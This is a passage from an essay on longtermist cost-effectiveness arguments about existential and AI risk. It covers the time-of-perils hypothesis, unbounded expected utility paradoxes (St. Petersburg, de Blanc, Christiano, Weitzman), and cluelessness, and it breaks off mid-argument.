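Tarsney's biosecurity example used a much lower baseline of 1%, but it has the same problem. If a 1% risk continues for ever, surviving this century is worth 100 centuries, or a trillion lives, and the programme costs $25,000 per life. It matches the vitamin programme at 7 trillion lives, which would require the risk in later centuries to fall to about 1 in 700, a seventh of the present risk. The full 10¹⁷ lives would require a risk of no more than about one in 10 million per century.

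### The time of perils

People who think the present risk is high can avoid Thorstad's conclusion if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. The time-of-perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

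Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. If humanity survives until 2100 or so, it can expect to last about another 10,000 centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk still lowers it by two percentage points, but the gain is now

0.02 × 10,000v = 200v,

which is 2,000 times as much as when the risk stayed at 20%. With 10 billion lives in each century, it is 2 trillion lives.

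The result depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk falls afterward. The table again shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, starting from 20%, using Thorstad's formula.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
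| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compared this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time that remains.

People who think the present risk is high usually reason that new technologies are dangerous. Future technologies will presumably be more powerful, so an advocate who expects the danger to pass has to explain why people will get better at controlling them quickly enough.

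Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad complained that neither explained how wisdom would reduce the risk by so much, and tried to estimate the effect of one part of it, international unity. Several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would care about at most 20 times as many people as those countries' governments do. Even if that made reducing existential risk 20 times as important to it, the effect would fall far short of the 2,000-fold reduction, from 20% to 0.01%, that the hypothesis requires.

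Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they should move workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. In his model, existential risk may rise for several centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considered this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but had two main doubts.

First, the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about risks from technology. Research meant to make people safer can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, so Ord thought that developing such a system would be a bad idea. Second, Aschenbrenner assumed that society spends the best possible amount on safety. Real governments have an incentive to leave the expense to other countries, and pessimists complain that governments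 spend far too little.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord put all natural risks over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. Thorstad doubted that colonists on Mars could stop an AI able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, because a disaster would take years to travel between them, but nobody will build those for a very long time.

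Thorstad set aside the argument that matters most for AI, which is that a safe superintelligence might prevent later catastrophes, for example by governing the world and stopping anyone from building a doomsday weapon. Someone who expects AI to be powerful enough to kill everyone has some reason to think it could also be powerful enough to prevent those catastrophes. That would explain why the risk is high now and could be very low later, without people becoming much wiser.

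The argument supports the hypothesis only as far as it is plausible that such a system would keep working for thousands of centuries and that people would get one soon after surviving the dangerous period. They might instead build several rival systems, or refuse to let any machine have so much power. Many would regard permanent rule by a machine as a catastrophe in itself. These are reasons to be unsure about the hypothesis, though they don't make it absurd.

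### Whether enough people will be born

Even a safe future could contain few people. In a book, the philosopher William MacAskill illustrated the size of the future with stick figures that each represent 10 billion people. He would need five million figures if 10 billion people lived in every century for 500 million years. In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) calculated that he might need only three, which represent 30 billion people.

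The population shrinks in the long run if women have fewer than about two children each. In the United States the average was 1.66 in 2020. Geruso and Spears used the United Nations' projections up to 2100 and then assumed that every country's birth rate would settle at the American level. Under that assumption, fewer than 30 billion people would be born after today, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to less than 10 million by 2445. The exact birth rate makes little difference, whether it is South America's 1.8 or South Korea's rate of about one.

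They found 27 countries with good records in which the average number of children over a woman's life has fallen below 1.9, and it hasn't risen above two again in any of them. A forecast they cite gives a 90% chance that global births will still be too low in 2300 to keep the population stable.

These are reasons to expect the population to shrink for a few centuries, but 10¹⁷ lives depend on what happens over 10 million centuries. Karpf's *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* accused Spears and Geruso of dismissing the possibility that future generations will want different things. Groups that have many children could also grow until they make up most of humanity. Geruso and Spears replied that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that many of their children leave. They also cited simulations in which such a group takes about 700 years to have a major effect on the world's population.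 That is too slow to prevent a steep decline, but almost all of the 10¹⁷ lives would still happen if the population then recovered and lasted a billion years.

A long population decline could do lasting damage if it left humanity too small to survive a disaster or maintain an advanced economy. Geruso and Spears described this as a risk worth studying, and *depopulation and longtermism*, a later summary of their work, repeats that it is not a certainty. They also allowed that artificial wombs or minds without human bodies might completely change the outlook. An advocate who relies on digital minds can set birth rates aside but has to defend the claim that those minds would have valuable lives.

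If Geruso and Spears's main projection came true, about 38 billion lives would be at stake, including those of people alive today. That is less than five times the present population. The biosecurity programme in Tarsney's example would then cost about $660,000 per life saved, so a donor should still prefer the vitamin programme.

### Tarsney's reply

Tarsney accepts that there are good reasons to doubt the enormous estimates. He also thinks very simple models tend to produce extreme numbers, and that adding detail usually brings the numbers down. But he argues that someone who maximizes expected value can't ignore a favourable model just because it is probably wrong.

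Suppose you are 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% and give the time of perils, with a later risk of 0.01%, the remaining 1%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 200v ≈ 2.1v.

About 95% of that value comes from the model you think is almost certainly wrong. Tarsney thinks giving the time-of-perils hypothesis a probability below roughly 0.1% would be overconfident. Even at 0.1%, the hypothesis would account for two-thirds of the value.

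A 10% cut gains a tenth of a century whether the constant risk is 20% or one in a million, so uncertainty about how high that risk is doesn't change the expected gain. Tarsney's reply works because later centuries might be safer than this one. A critic can keep the expected gain below 0.2*v* only by giving this version of the hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 2,000 or less, and Thorstad's objections to the arguments for it don't justify a probability that low.

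Tarsney makes the related point that uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude can raise the average far above your best estimate. Suppose your best estimate is that 10¹⁷ people will live in the future, but you think the true number is equally likely to be ten times smaller or ten times larger. The average of 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ is about 5 × 10¹⁷, five times your estimate. If you could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, the average would be about 500 times your estimate. The average rises because the true number can be at most 10¹⁷ below your estimate but many times that above it.

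This can make the upper limit matter more than anything else you believe. Suppose you spread your confidence evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10¹¹ lives to the 10⁴⁵ of the digital future. Your middle estimate would be 10²⁸, but the average would be about 10⁴³. If you decided that simulated people don't count and stopped at 10³⁰, the average would drop to about 2 × 10²⁸. The average would therefore depend mainly on whether you counted simulated people, and hardly at all on what you thought was likely to happen. It also depends on the choice to spread your confidence evenly. Someone who thinks each tenfold increase is at least a hundred times less likely than the last would get an average near the bottom of the range.

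Tarsney's reply answers the claim that the expected number of future lives is modest. Whether he also concedes that the case depends on improbable models depends on how many future lives an advocate needs. The donor in his biosecurity example needs 7 trillion lives to be at stake. If the risk stays at 1% a century, a trillion already are. The table shows roughly how likely a better future has to be to supply the rest.

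| Favourable future | Lives at stake | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Later risk of 0.01% a century | 10¹⁴ | 6% |
| A billion years on Earth | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 17,000 |
| Biological people around 10¹³ stars | 10³⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Digital people around 10¹³ stars | 10⁴⁵ | 6 × 10⁻³³ |

People can reasonably argue about whether later centuries have a 6% chance of being fairly safe, using the evidence on wisdom, wealth and technology. A donor who accepts that figure isn't doing anything like paying the mugger, at least as far as the size of the future is concerned. People often act on probabilities as low as 1 in 17,000. But nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of a settled supercluster from a 10⁻³³ chance.

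Tarsney points out that the expected stakes would still be enormous if we gave Bostrom's digital future a one in a billion billion chance. If that future held 10⁴⁵ lives, the expected number of lives would be 10²⁷. The arithmetic is right, but it won't persuade a critic who objects to acting on probabilities this small.

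## Checking whether an expected value exists when outcomes have no limit

Bostrom's future of 10⁴⁵ digital lives may be very unlikely, but you can multiply the number of lives by its probability and get a finite result. If the number of possible lives has no upper limit, you have to add up infinitely many of these products, and the sum may not converge. If it doesn't, you can't use expected value to rank your options, however carefully you estimate the probabilities.

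### The St. Petersburg game

The standard example is the St. Petersburg game, a gambling problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and you win 2ⁿ dollars if that takes *n* tosses.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
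| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1 |

Each possible result adds one dollar to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible results, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. Every prize is finite, and three times out of four you'll win $4 or less, yet someone who maximizes expected money should pay any price for a ticket.

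The sum has no finite value only if the probabilities shrink too slowly to offset the growth of the prizes. A very large top prize isn't enough. If the game stopped after 40 tosses, a ticket would be worth $40, although the top prize would be over a trillion dollars. Unlimited prizes aren't enough either. If the chance of winning 2ⁿ dollars were 2/3ⁿ (2/3 for the smallest prize, 2/9 for the next, and so on), the results would contribute 4/3, 8/9, 16/27 and so on, for a total of exactly $4.

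Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that an extra dollar matters less as you get richer, perhaps because the value of money grows with its square root. The ticket is then worth the same as a sure $5.83. But if the prizes are 4ⁿ dollars instead, their square roots are 2ⁿ, and every possible result again adds 1 to the expected utility. Prizes can be chosen to cause the same problem for any utility function without an upper limit.

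The ticket has an infinite expected value even if you doubt that any bank could pay such prizes. As in Pascal's wager, any positive probability that the offer is honest is enough, even one in a quadrillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reply to Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, who call the paradox contagious. Every other option that leaves you some chance of playing one day also has an infinite expected value. A health programme that saves 50 people then has the same infinite expected value as one that saves nobody, and the calculation gives you no reason to prefer the first.

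If losses are unlimited too, the expected value may be undefined rather than infinite. Suppose the outcomes contribute +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on to the expected value. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and adding the contributions in a different order can give a different result.

### Beliefs that always contain such a game

Baumann advised Pascal to assign a lower probability to the mugger's promise as the promised reward grew. If a reasoner could lower the probabilities quickly enough for every possible reward, expected values would exist even when outcomes have no limit. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that a reasoner who considers a very wide range of hypotheses cannot do this.

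The theorem is about an agent that tries an action it hasn't tried before and cares about what the world does in response. It has three conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every rule that a computer program could follow and that fits the data so far.
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability, and a computer can calculate a positive number that the probability doesn't fall below.
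- The size of the agent's utility, ignoring whether it is good or bad, is always at least as great as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of the action doesn't converge. When a computer can calculate the utility function, the expected utility converges only if that function is bounded.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose all programs are listed in order and B(*j*) is the largest number that any of the first *j* programs produces. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, however fast that function grows. For each program that produces a number, there is a hypothesis that the world behaves exactly as it has so far and then produces an outcome with utility at least as large as that number. This hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the program, so its probability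 can't shrink faster than some computable rate. Infinitely many of these hypotheses therefore have enough utility to offset their low probability, and each adds at least 1 to the expected-value sum, so the sum can't converge.

More evidence wouldn't help, since any finite record is compatible with infinitely many hypotheses of this kind. Yudkowsky raised the same worry in Pascal's mugging, but it arises even when no mugger makes a threat.

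*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, a second paper by de Blanc (2009), extended the result to an agent that chooses a policy for all its future actions. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and always undefined if utility has no lower limit either. This version assumes that the agent cares only about what it perceives, which de Blanc compared to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The proof therefore doesn't cover someone who wants future people to have good lives, though de Blanc thought a similar proof might cover other utility functions.

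De Blanc listed several ways to avoid undefined expected values. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function. Another is to consider fewer hypotheses, as most of us do in practice. But then you have to choose which ones to leave out, and it is hard to justify treating a hypothesis as false just because it involves enormous outcomes.

### The traveller who wastes her taxi fare

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that an infinite expected value leads to bad choices. They describe Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, but less than an infinitely valuable prize, because it is certain to pay only a finite amount. No sure prize is therefore worth exactly as much to her as the ticket.

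Someone across town offers Lin $100 and a ticket to a separate St. Petersburg game in exchange for her own ticket. The taxi costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the other game has ended and its ticket pays $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same if the other ticket had paid a million dollars, or any other amount, so the trip was certain to leave her $50 poorer than staying at home.

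Lin would therefore have done better, by her own standards, to commit to the exchange before finding out what the other ticket was worth. In a variation, she pays $50 to avoid a meeting at which she would learn the result of her own game, because she knows that any result would make her exchange her winnings for something she now considers worse. She also rejects good advice from a friend who shares her values and beliefs. Suppose the friend has seen the result of the other game but may only tell her whether to trade. The friend will always say no, and Lin, who doesn't know the result, will still want to trade.

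Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, if you would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, you should prefer it before you know the answer, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. Decision theorists widely accept the principle for questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it, such as avoiding pointless losses and never paying to stay ignorant, apply equally well when there are infinitely many.

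Their argument doesn't rule out infinite value. A child could consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park without having any of Lin's problems, if the only other possibility were staying at home. The problems arise when there is an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the one before. This can happen even if every outcome has finite value, and Pascal's wager can avoid it despite offering an infinite reward.

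### Trading away every possible prize

Lin might have avoided the wasted taxi fare by predicting what she would do when she arrived. Tarsney gives an example, presented below with simple numbers, in which foresight doesn't help.

The Green game pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, depending on how long a green coin takes to end the game. The Blue game uses a separate blue coin and pays 4, 8, 16 and so on. You can play either Blue or a better version, Double Blue, which uses the same blue coin but pays 8, 16, 32 and so on. If you pick Double Blue, you see your prize and can then swap it for a ticket to the Green game.

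1. Whatever prize you win at Double Blue, you'll prefer the Green ticket, because you value the Green game above any finite prize.
2. You can foresee this, so choosing Double Blue really means ending up with Green.
3. Blue is better than Green, so you choose Blue.

Choosing Double Blue and keeping the prize would have given you twice as much, however the blue coin landed. But you know that whatever prize you got from Double Blue, you would swap it for a ticket that you consider worse than Double Blue itself.

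Tarsney's argument doesn't require calculating expected values. A fanatic can always find prizes good enough to build a game that is better than each of its possible results. Besides fanaticism, the argument needs consistent preferences and stochastic dominance, the rule that you should prefer one option to another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

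A fanatic could reply that you should make a plan and stick to it. Tarsney doubts that a past decision should bind you when you have good reasons to do something else. He thinks the fanatic would do better to accept that even rational people will sometimes make choices like this when infinitely many outcomes are possible. Accepting this isn't absurd, since nobody is likely to meet a person who can run these games. But a fanatic who accepts it will find it harder to defend fanaticism by pointing out that its rivals sometimes recommend inconsistent choices.

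### A gamble that is better than itself

In Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), the problem goes deeper than strange choices. Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, showed that three reasonable-looking conditions contradict one another:

- You never prefer A to B and B to A at the same time.
- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. In other words, you would give up any of them for an even chance of the next one and nothing otherwise.
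- If you replace every part of a gamble with something you prefer, you prefer the new gamble. This must hold even if the gamble has infinitely many parts.

Suppose each prize is three times as good as the last. A gamble gives you a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of a prize worth 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on. Now replace each result with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. You toss for 1 instead of getting nothing, for 3 instead of getting 1, and for 9 instead of getting 3. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better than the old one.

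But the new gamble gives you a 1/4 chance of the prize worth 1, because you got nothing half the time before and now win a coin toss in half of those cases. The chance of 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8. The chance of 9 is 1/16, and the chance of nothing is still 1/2. These are the same prizes and chances as in the original gamble, so you have preferred the original gamble to itself.

If both good and bad outcomes are unlimited, an even weaker version of the third condition fails. For example, a gamble could have a 1/2 chance of +1, a 1/4 chance of −3, a 1/8 chance of +9, a 1/16 chance of −27, and so on. If you pair the outcomes in order, starting with +1 and −3, every pair is bad on average. If you instead leave +1 on its own and pair −3 with +9, −27 with +81, and so on, every group is good on average. The whole gamble is therefore both worse and better than nothing, depending on the grouping.

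Christiano thought the easiest solution was to give up unbounded utilities. He considered giving up the weaker condition so drastic that he initially suggested people committed to unbounded utilities should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. He later became more sympathetic to giving up versions of the third condition.

Readers challenged the assumption that you must have preferences about every imaginable gamble. One argued that unbounded utilities are fine as long as extreme events are unlikely enough, as in the version of the St. Petersburg game that was worth $4. Christiano answered that, as far as he could tell, his own expected number of happy people diverged, as in the original St. Petersburg game. Both could be right, because whether the sum converges depends on what a person believes about the most extreme possibilities, and few people have beliefs precise enough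 to settle this.

*utility need not be bounded* argues that standard axiom systems, including the statistician Leonard Savage's, imply bounded utilities only because they handle infinite games badly. It presents a modified version of Savage's system that allows unbounded utility. A consistent theory of this kind may be possible, but it has to reject at least one assumption behind the impossibility results.

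### The dismal theorem

The best-known practical case comes from climate economics. In 2009, Martin Weitzman proved that, under certain conditions, society should be willing to give up an unlimited share of its present consumption to make the future slightly safer. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman starts from how little we know about extreme warming. Even if the possible outcomes follow an ordinary bell curve, we have too few observations to know how wide the curve is. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a distribution with a heavy tail, where disasters become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman combined this with a standard utility function in which the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

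A simplified example works like the St. Petersburg game in reverse. Suppose there is a 1% chance of runaway warming. If it happens, there is a 1/2 chance that consumption falls to half of today's level, a 1/4 chance that it falls to a quarter, a 1/8 chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. With γ at 2 in the utility functions that Jones used, the loss of utility is 1 in the first case, 3 in the second, 7 in the third and 1,023 in the tenth. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1, so the sum is infinite. The expected loss is still infinite after multiplying by the 1% chance of runaway warming, and would be even if that chance were one in a billion.

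William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied that the result holds only under special conditions. People must be strongly averse to risk, with a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The tail must also be heavy enough. If the probabilities in the example were 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, the expected loss given runaway warming would be only 2 units. With logarithmic utility and the original probabilities, it would be about 1.4. Nordhaus added that society must be unable to learn and act in time, but that people would probably notice a slow disaster and respond.

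He also questioned whether anyone should have such a utility function. Someone with that function would spend a large part of the world's income to deflect an asteroid that could reduce consumption to zero, however unlikely it was to hit.

Weitzman agreed that setting a floor under the worst outcome could avoid the infinity, but warned that the answer might then depend heavily on where the floor was. In the example, lowering the floor from about a thousandth of today's consumption to about a millionth doubles the expected loss if γ is 2 and multiplies it by about a thousand if γ is 3. Nordhaus was right that the theorem doesn't apply to every uncertain disaster, but Weitzman's warning can matter even when the expected loss is finite.

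The expected loss from killing everyone alive today can't be infinite, because the population is finite and, on Jones's scale, no one alive today can lose more than 6 units a year by dying. The expected loss could be infinite if AI might keep people alive in ever worse conditions, or if we count an unlimited number of future lives.

### Whether arguments about AI need unlimited outcomes

The expected value exists in most published arguments about AI risk. Wiblin's calculation doesn't need an enormous future, and neither does Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending. Bostrom's estimates for the Virgo Supercluster are huge but finite. Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but their sum of discounted utility still converges. As consumption grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, while discounting reduces the weight of each year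 by a fixed percentage.

One exception is an argument *for* taking risks, Jones's calculation with logarithmic utility and infinite consumption.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) comes closer to an AI version of the dismal theorem. In its model, a program's fitness can settle at a stable level in the long run while the programs' expected utility does not. Even a small chance of a single catastrophic program could send expected utility towards minus infinity. Expected utility does settle if average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness. The need for these assumptions limits what can be proved with the model, but it doesn't show that any real program could do unlimited harm.

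A model of humanity's future can also unintentionally have an infinite expected value, as the St. Petersburg game does. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century and each century is 25% more valuable than the last. The chance of reaching each century is 0.8 times the chance of reaching the one before. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, every century adds the same amount to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If value instead grows in proportion to the cube of time, the fastest growth in Thorstad's table, the expected value is finite, because a constant risk eventually reduces the chance of survival faster than the value of a century rises.

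Uncertainty about risk can have the same effect, even without growth. Suppose you think the risk per century is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20% and will never change. There is a 1/2 chance that it lies between 10% and 20%, in which case humanity can expect about 6 more centuries. There is a 1/4 chance that it lies between 5% and 10%, which gives about 13 centuries, and a 1/8 chance that it lies between 2.5% and 5%, which gives about 27. Each range adds around three centuries to the average, and the ranges keep halving toward zero without end, so this reasonable-looking guess about risk implies an infinitely long expected future.

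Physical limits prevent this. If the future can't last more than a billion years, the expected length in the second example is only about 74 centuries. With a limit of a trillion years, it is about 109 centuries. In the first example, the value of a century would grow by a factor of about 10⁹⁷ within 1,000 centuries. If value depends on how many people there are, the observable universe doesn't contain enough atoms for that many people. We can also never reach most galaxies because the universe is expanding, and those we could reach contain limited energy. One reader of *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* pointed out that a limited region can hold only so much information, so there may be only finitely many possible outcomes. In that case, Christiano's proofs don't apply.

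But physicists could be wrong about these limits. Perhaps there is some way to create energy or to escape the end of the universe. If the expected number of lives is infinite given that possibility, the overall expectation is infinite too, even for someone who is 99.9999% sure that the limits are real. Arguing that one person is very unlikely to affect so many lives doesn't help much. Christiano replied that if one decision could affect a gigantic number of people, there could also be that many people making ordinary decisions like yours. Their choices would resemble yours, so even ordinary decisions, such as which sandwich to eat, would have gigantic stakes.

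A defender of AI safety can answer that every cause faces this problem. The vitamin programme might also have some tiny effect on an unlimited future, so a critic can't use the infinity to show that the money should go there instead. A government can also choose the safer of two AI policies that cost the same without calculating an expected value, if the safer policy leads to a better result under every theory of physics the government takes seriously.

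This comparison stops working when a policy that makes extinction less likely also causes harm. If the policy would lead to a million deaths today, someone who counts only present people, or a future of at most 10¹⁷ lives, has a finite number to weigh against those deaths, but someone who counts an unlimited future does not. An advocate of the policy can therefore exclude the theories on which the limits fail, perhaps because they are too improbable to act on. A critic can then fairly ask why a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of a settled supercluster should still be included.

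## Testing whether new evidence would reverse the conclusion

Some critics of arguments from enormous stakes say the conclusion is fragile, because a slight change in the evidence would reverse it. Others say no realistic evidence could reverse it, because whatever probability remains will be enough to support it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, often encountered the kind of reasoning that leads critics to complain that evidence makes no difference. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he described people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. Suppose such a charity wants $1 million, which would save about 290 people through the vitamin programme. If 10¹⁶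 lives are at stake, a 3-in-100-trillion chance of preventing extinction is enough for the charity to save as many lives in expectation. An advocate who first estimated the chance at one in a million could learn that this was ten million times too high and still recommend the donation.

That advocate has considered only how the charity might help. If its work might also cause the catastrophe, the case for donating depends on the chance that it prevents the catastrophe minus the chance that it causes it. When the stakes are enormous, the size of this difference is nearly irrelevant, but the conclusion depends on whether it is positive or negative. The argument can therefore be insensitive to evidence about how much good an action does, even though a little evidence that the action does more harm than good could reverse the conclusion.

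### An action that might backfire

Suppose an action has a 2-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction and a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing it. On balance, it lowers the risk by one in a billion. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake (Bostrom's conservative figure), the action is worth 10 million lives. If new evidence then raises the chance of causing extinction to 3 in a billion, the action is worth minus 10 million lives.

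| | Chance of averting extinction | Chance of causing it | Value if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake | Value if 8 billion are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, before the new evidence | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | +10 million | +8 |
| Action, after the new evidence | 2 in a billion | 3 in a billion | −10 million | −8 |
| Government programme | 0.11% | 0.01% | +10 trillion | +8 million |

Counting only present lives doesn't stop the reversal, because the same stakes multiply both the chance of benefit and the chance of harm, but it does let other considerations matter. Suppose the action would also save 100 people from malaria for certain. With 8 billion lives at stake, the action is worth 108 lives before the new evidence and 92 after, so it is worth doing either way if it is affordable. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the 100 people barely affect the total, and the decision depends on whether the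 chance of harm is 1 or 3 in a billion, a difference it's hard to imagine a study detecting.

The government programme in the bottom row lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points on balance, which saves 8 million lives in expectation. Discovering an overlooked danger that adds 2 in a billion to the chance of harm would reduce that number by 16. To reverse the conclusion, an overlooked danger would have to add more than one in 1,000, and people are much more likely to notice a danger that large. Evidence about the known dangers would have to show that they are eleven times as large as officials estimated.

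The net change in risk doesn't show how easily new evidence could reverse the conclusion. A treaty might have a 10.1% chance of averting a catastrophe by ending a race to build AI and a 10% chance of causing one by provoking a race. On net it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but if new evidence raised the estimated chance of harm from 10% to 10.2%, the treaty would be expected to increase the risk. Anyone judging such a proposal should ask for both chances and how well the evidence supports each.

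### Cluelessness

Philosophers call a more general version of this worry cluelessness. Almost everything we do has consequences we can't foresee, and these may matter far more than the ones we can. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and those children's lives matter more than one safe crossing. The effects probably won't cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will typically be about 80 away from zero.

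Greaves thinks this kind of cluelessness is harmless. For any story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. You should therefore consider the two equally likely, and they cancel out in the expected value calculation, even though the actual consequences won't. The same reasoning lets Balfour's Pascal set aside the diplomat he might hit on the way to the shops, because a collision is just as likely on the way to either shop. The orange packaging is harder to dismiss, since only one shop has it.

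James Lenman, whom Greaves is answering, objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself when applied carelessly. If I'm about to take a book from a shelf you've never seen, you might put the probability that it's red at ½, because it's either red or not, or at 1/10, because it might be any of ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle still works in some cases, such as a coin toss, and that medical statisticians depend on something like it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short reply that considers the whole problem worse than Greaves does, denies that she can separate the harmless cases from the serious ones.

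Greaves thinks the serious cases are those where we have some reason to expect an action's unforeseen effects to be good, some reason to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Evaluators count the young children it saves. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

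Greaves suggests that in such cases a rational person might have a whole set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose your evidence supports any chance of harm between 1 and 3 in a billion for the action in the table. Its expected value then ranges from +10 million to −10 million lives. A permissive rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better on *every* probability in the set, so you may either act or refrain. A strict rule forbids an option if some alternative is better on *any* of them, so you may do neither. Greaves also considers whether there may be no definite answer, and she takes seriously the sceptical reply that you should settle on one probability and maximize expected value as usual.

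Under the permissive rule, nobody is obliged to take an action as doubtful as the one in the table, however large the stakes. But critics can't conclude that the money should go to a health charity instead, because Greaves's main example of cluelessness is a health charity. The government programme, however, is better than doing nothing if every reasonable estimate puts its net reduction in risk between 0.05 and 0.2 percentage points, at least if its other effects are small by comparison.

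### AI safety work that raises the risk

Work on AI safety often has the structure that worries Greaves. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably could prevent them from escaping human control. It also makes them more useful, which attracts investment and may bring dangerous systems sooner. Publicity about what AI might soon be able to do could persuade governments to regulate it, or to race each other to build it. People in the field often suspect that some respected projects are making things worse, but disagree about which ones.

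Suppose each career in AI safety changes the risk of extinction by one in a million, but some careers increase the risk. A career costs $10 million, as before.

| Share of careers that raise the risk | Present lives saved per career | Cost per life | Lives saved per career if 10¹⁷ are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | $1,250 | 100 billion |
| 20% | 4,800 | $2,083 | 60 billion |
| 40% | 1,600 | $6,250 | 20 billion |
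| 49% | 160 | $62,500 | 2 billion |
| 51% | −160 | | −2 billion |

A donor who counts only present lives should prefer the vitamin programme once about a third of careers do harm, well before the field as a whole becomes harmful. Someone who counts 10¹⁷ lives should still strongly support the field when 49% of careers do harm, but pay to have it shut down at 51%. Their conclusion is much harder to change than the first donor's until the share gets close to half, where it becomes much easier to change.

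But donors don't have to fund these careers at random. A donor who can tell even somewhat better than chance which kinds of work are likely to backfire can avoid many of them. Showing that half of all AI safety work does harm would therefore be a strong argument against funding the field indiscriminately, but a weak one against funding a particular project that people have good reason to think is safe.

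### Pulling rough estimates towards a prior

Karnofsky answered that we shouldn't take rough estimates at face value. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not as good as one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. For this reason, BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. If you do the same for the restaurants, the first scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

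Statisticians call what you would expect before seeing the estimate a prior. Suppose your prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. The estimate is *x*, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation *e*. The adjusted estimate is then

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

The rougher the estimate, the less it counts. If *m* is 0 and *s* is 1, an estimate of 10 becomes 5 when *e* is 1, but only about 0.1 when *e* is 10.

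Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging by assuming that the error in an extravagant claim is as large as the claim itself. With a prior average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claimed value of *x* becomes

x/(x² + 1).
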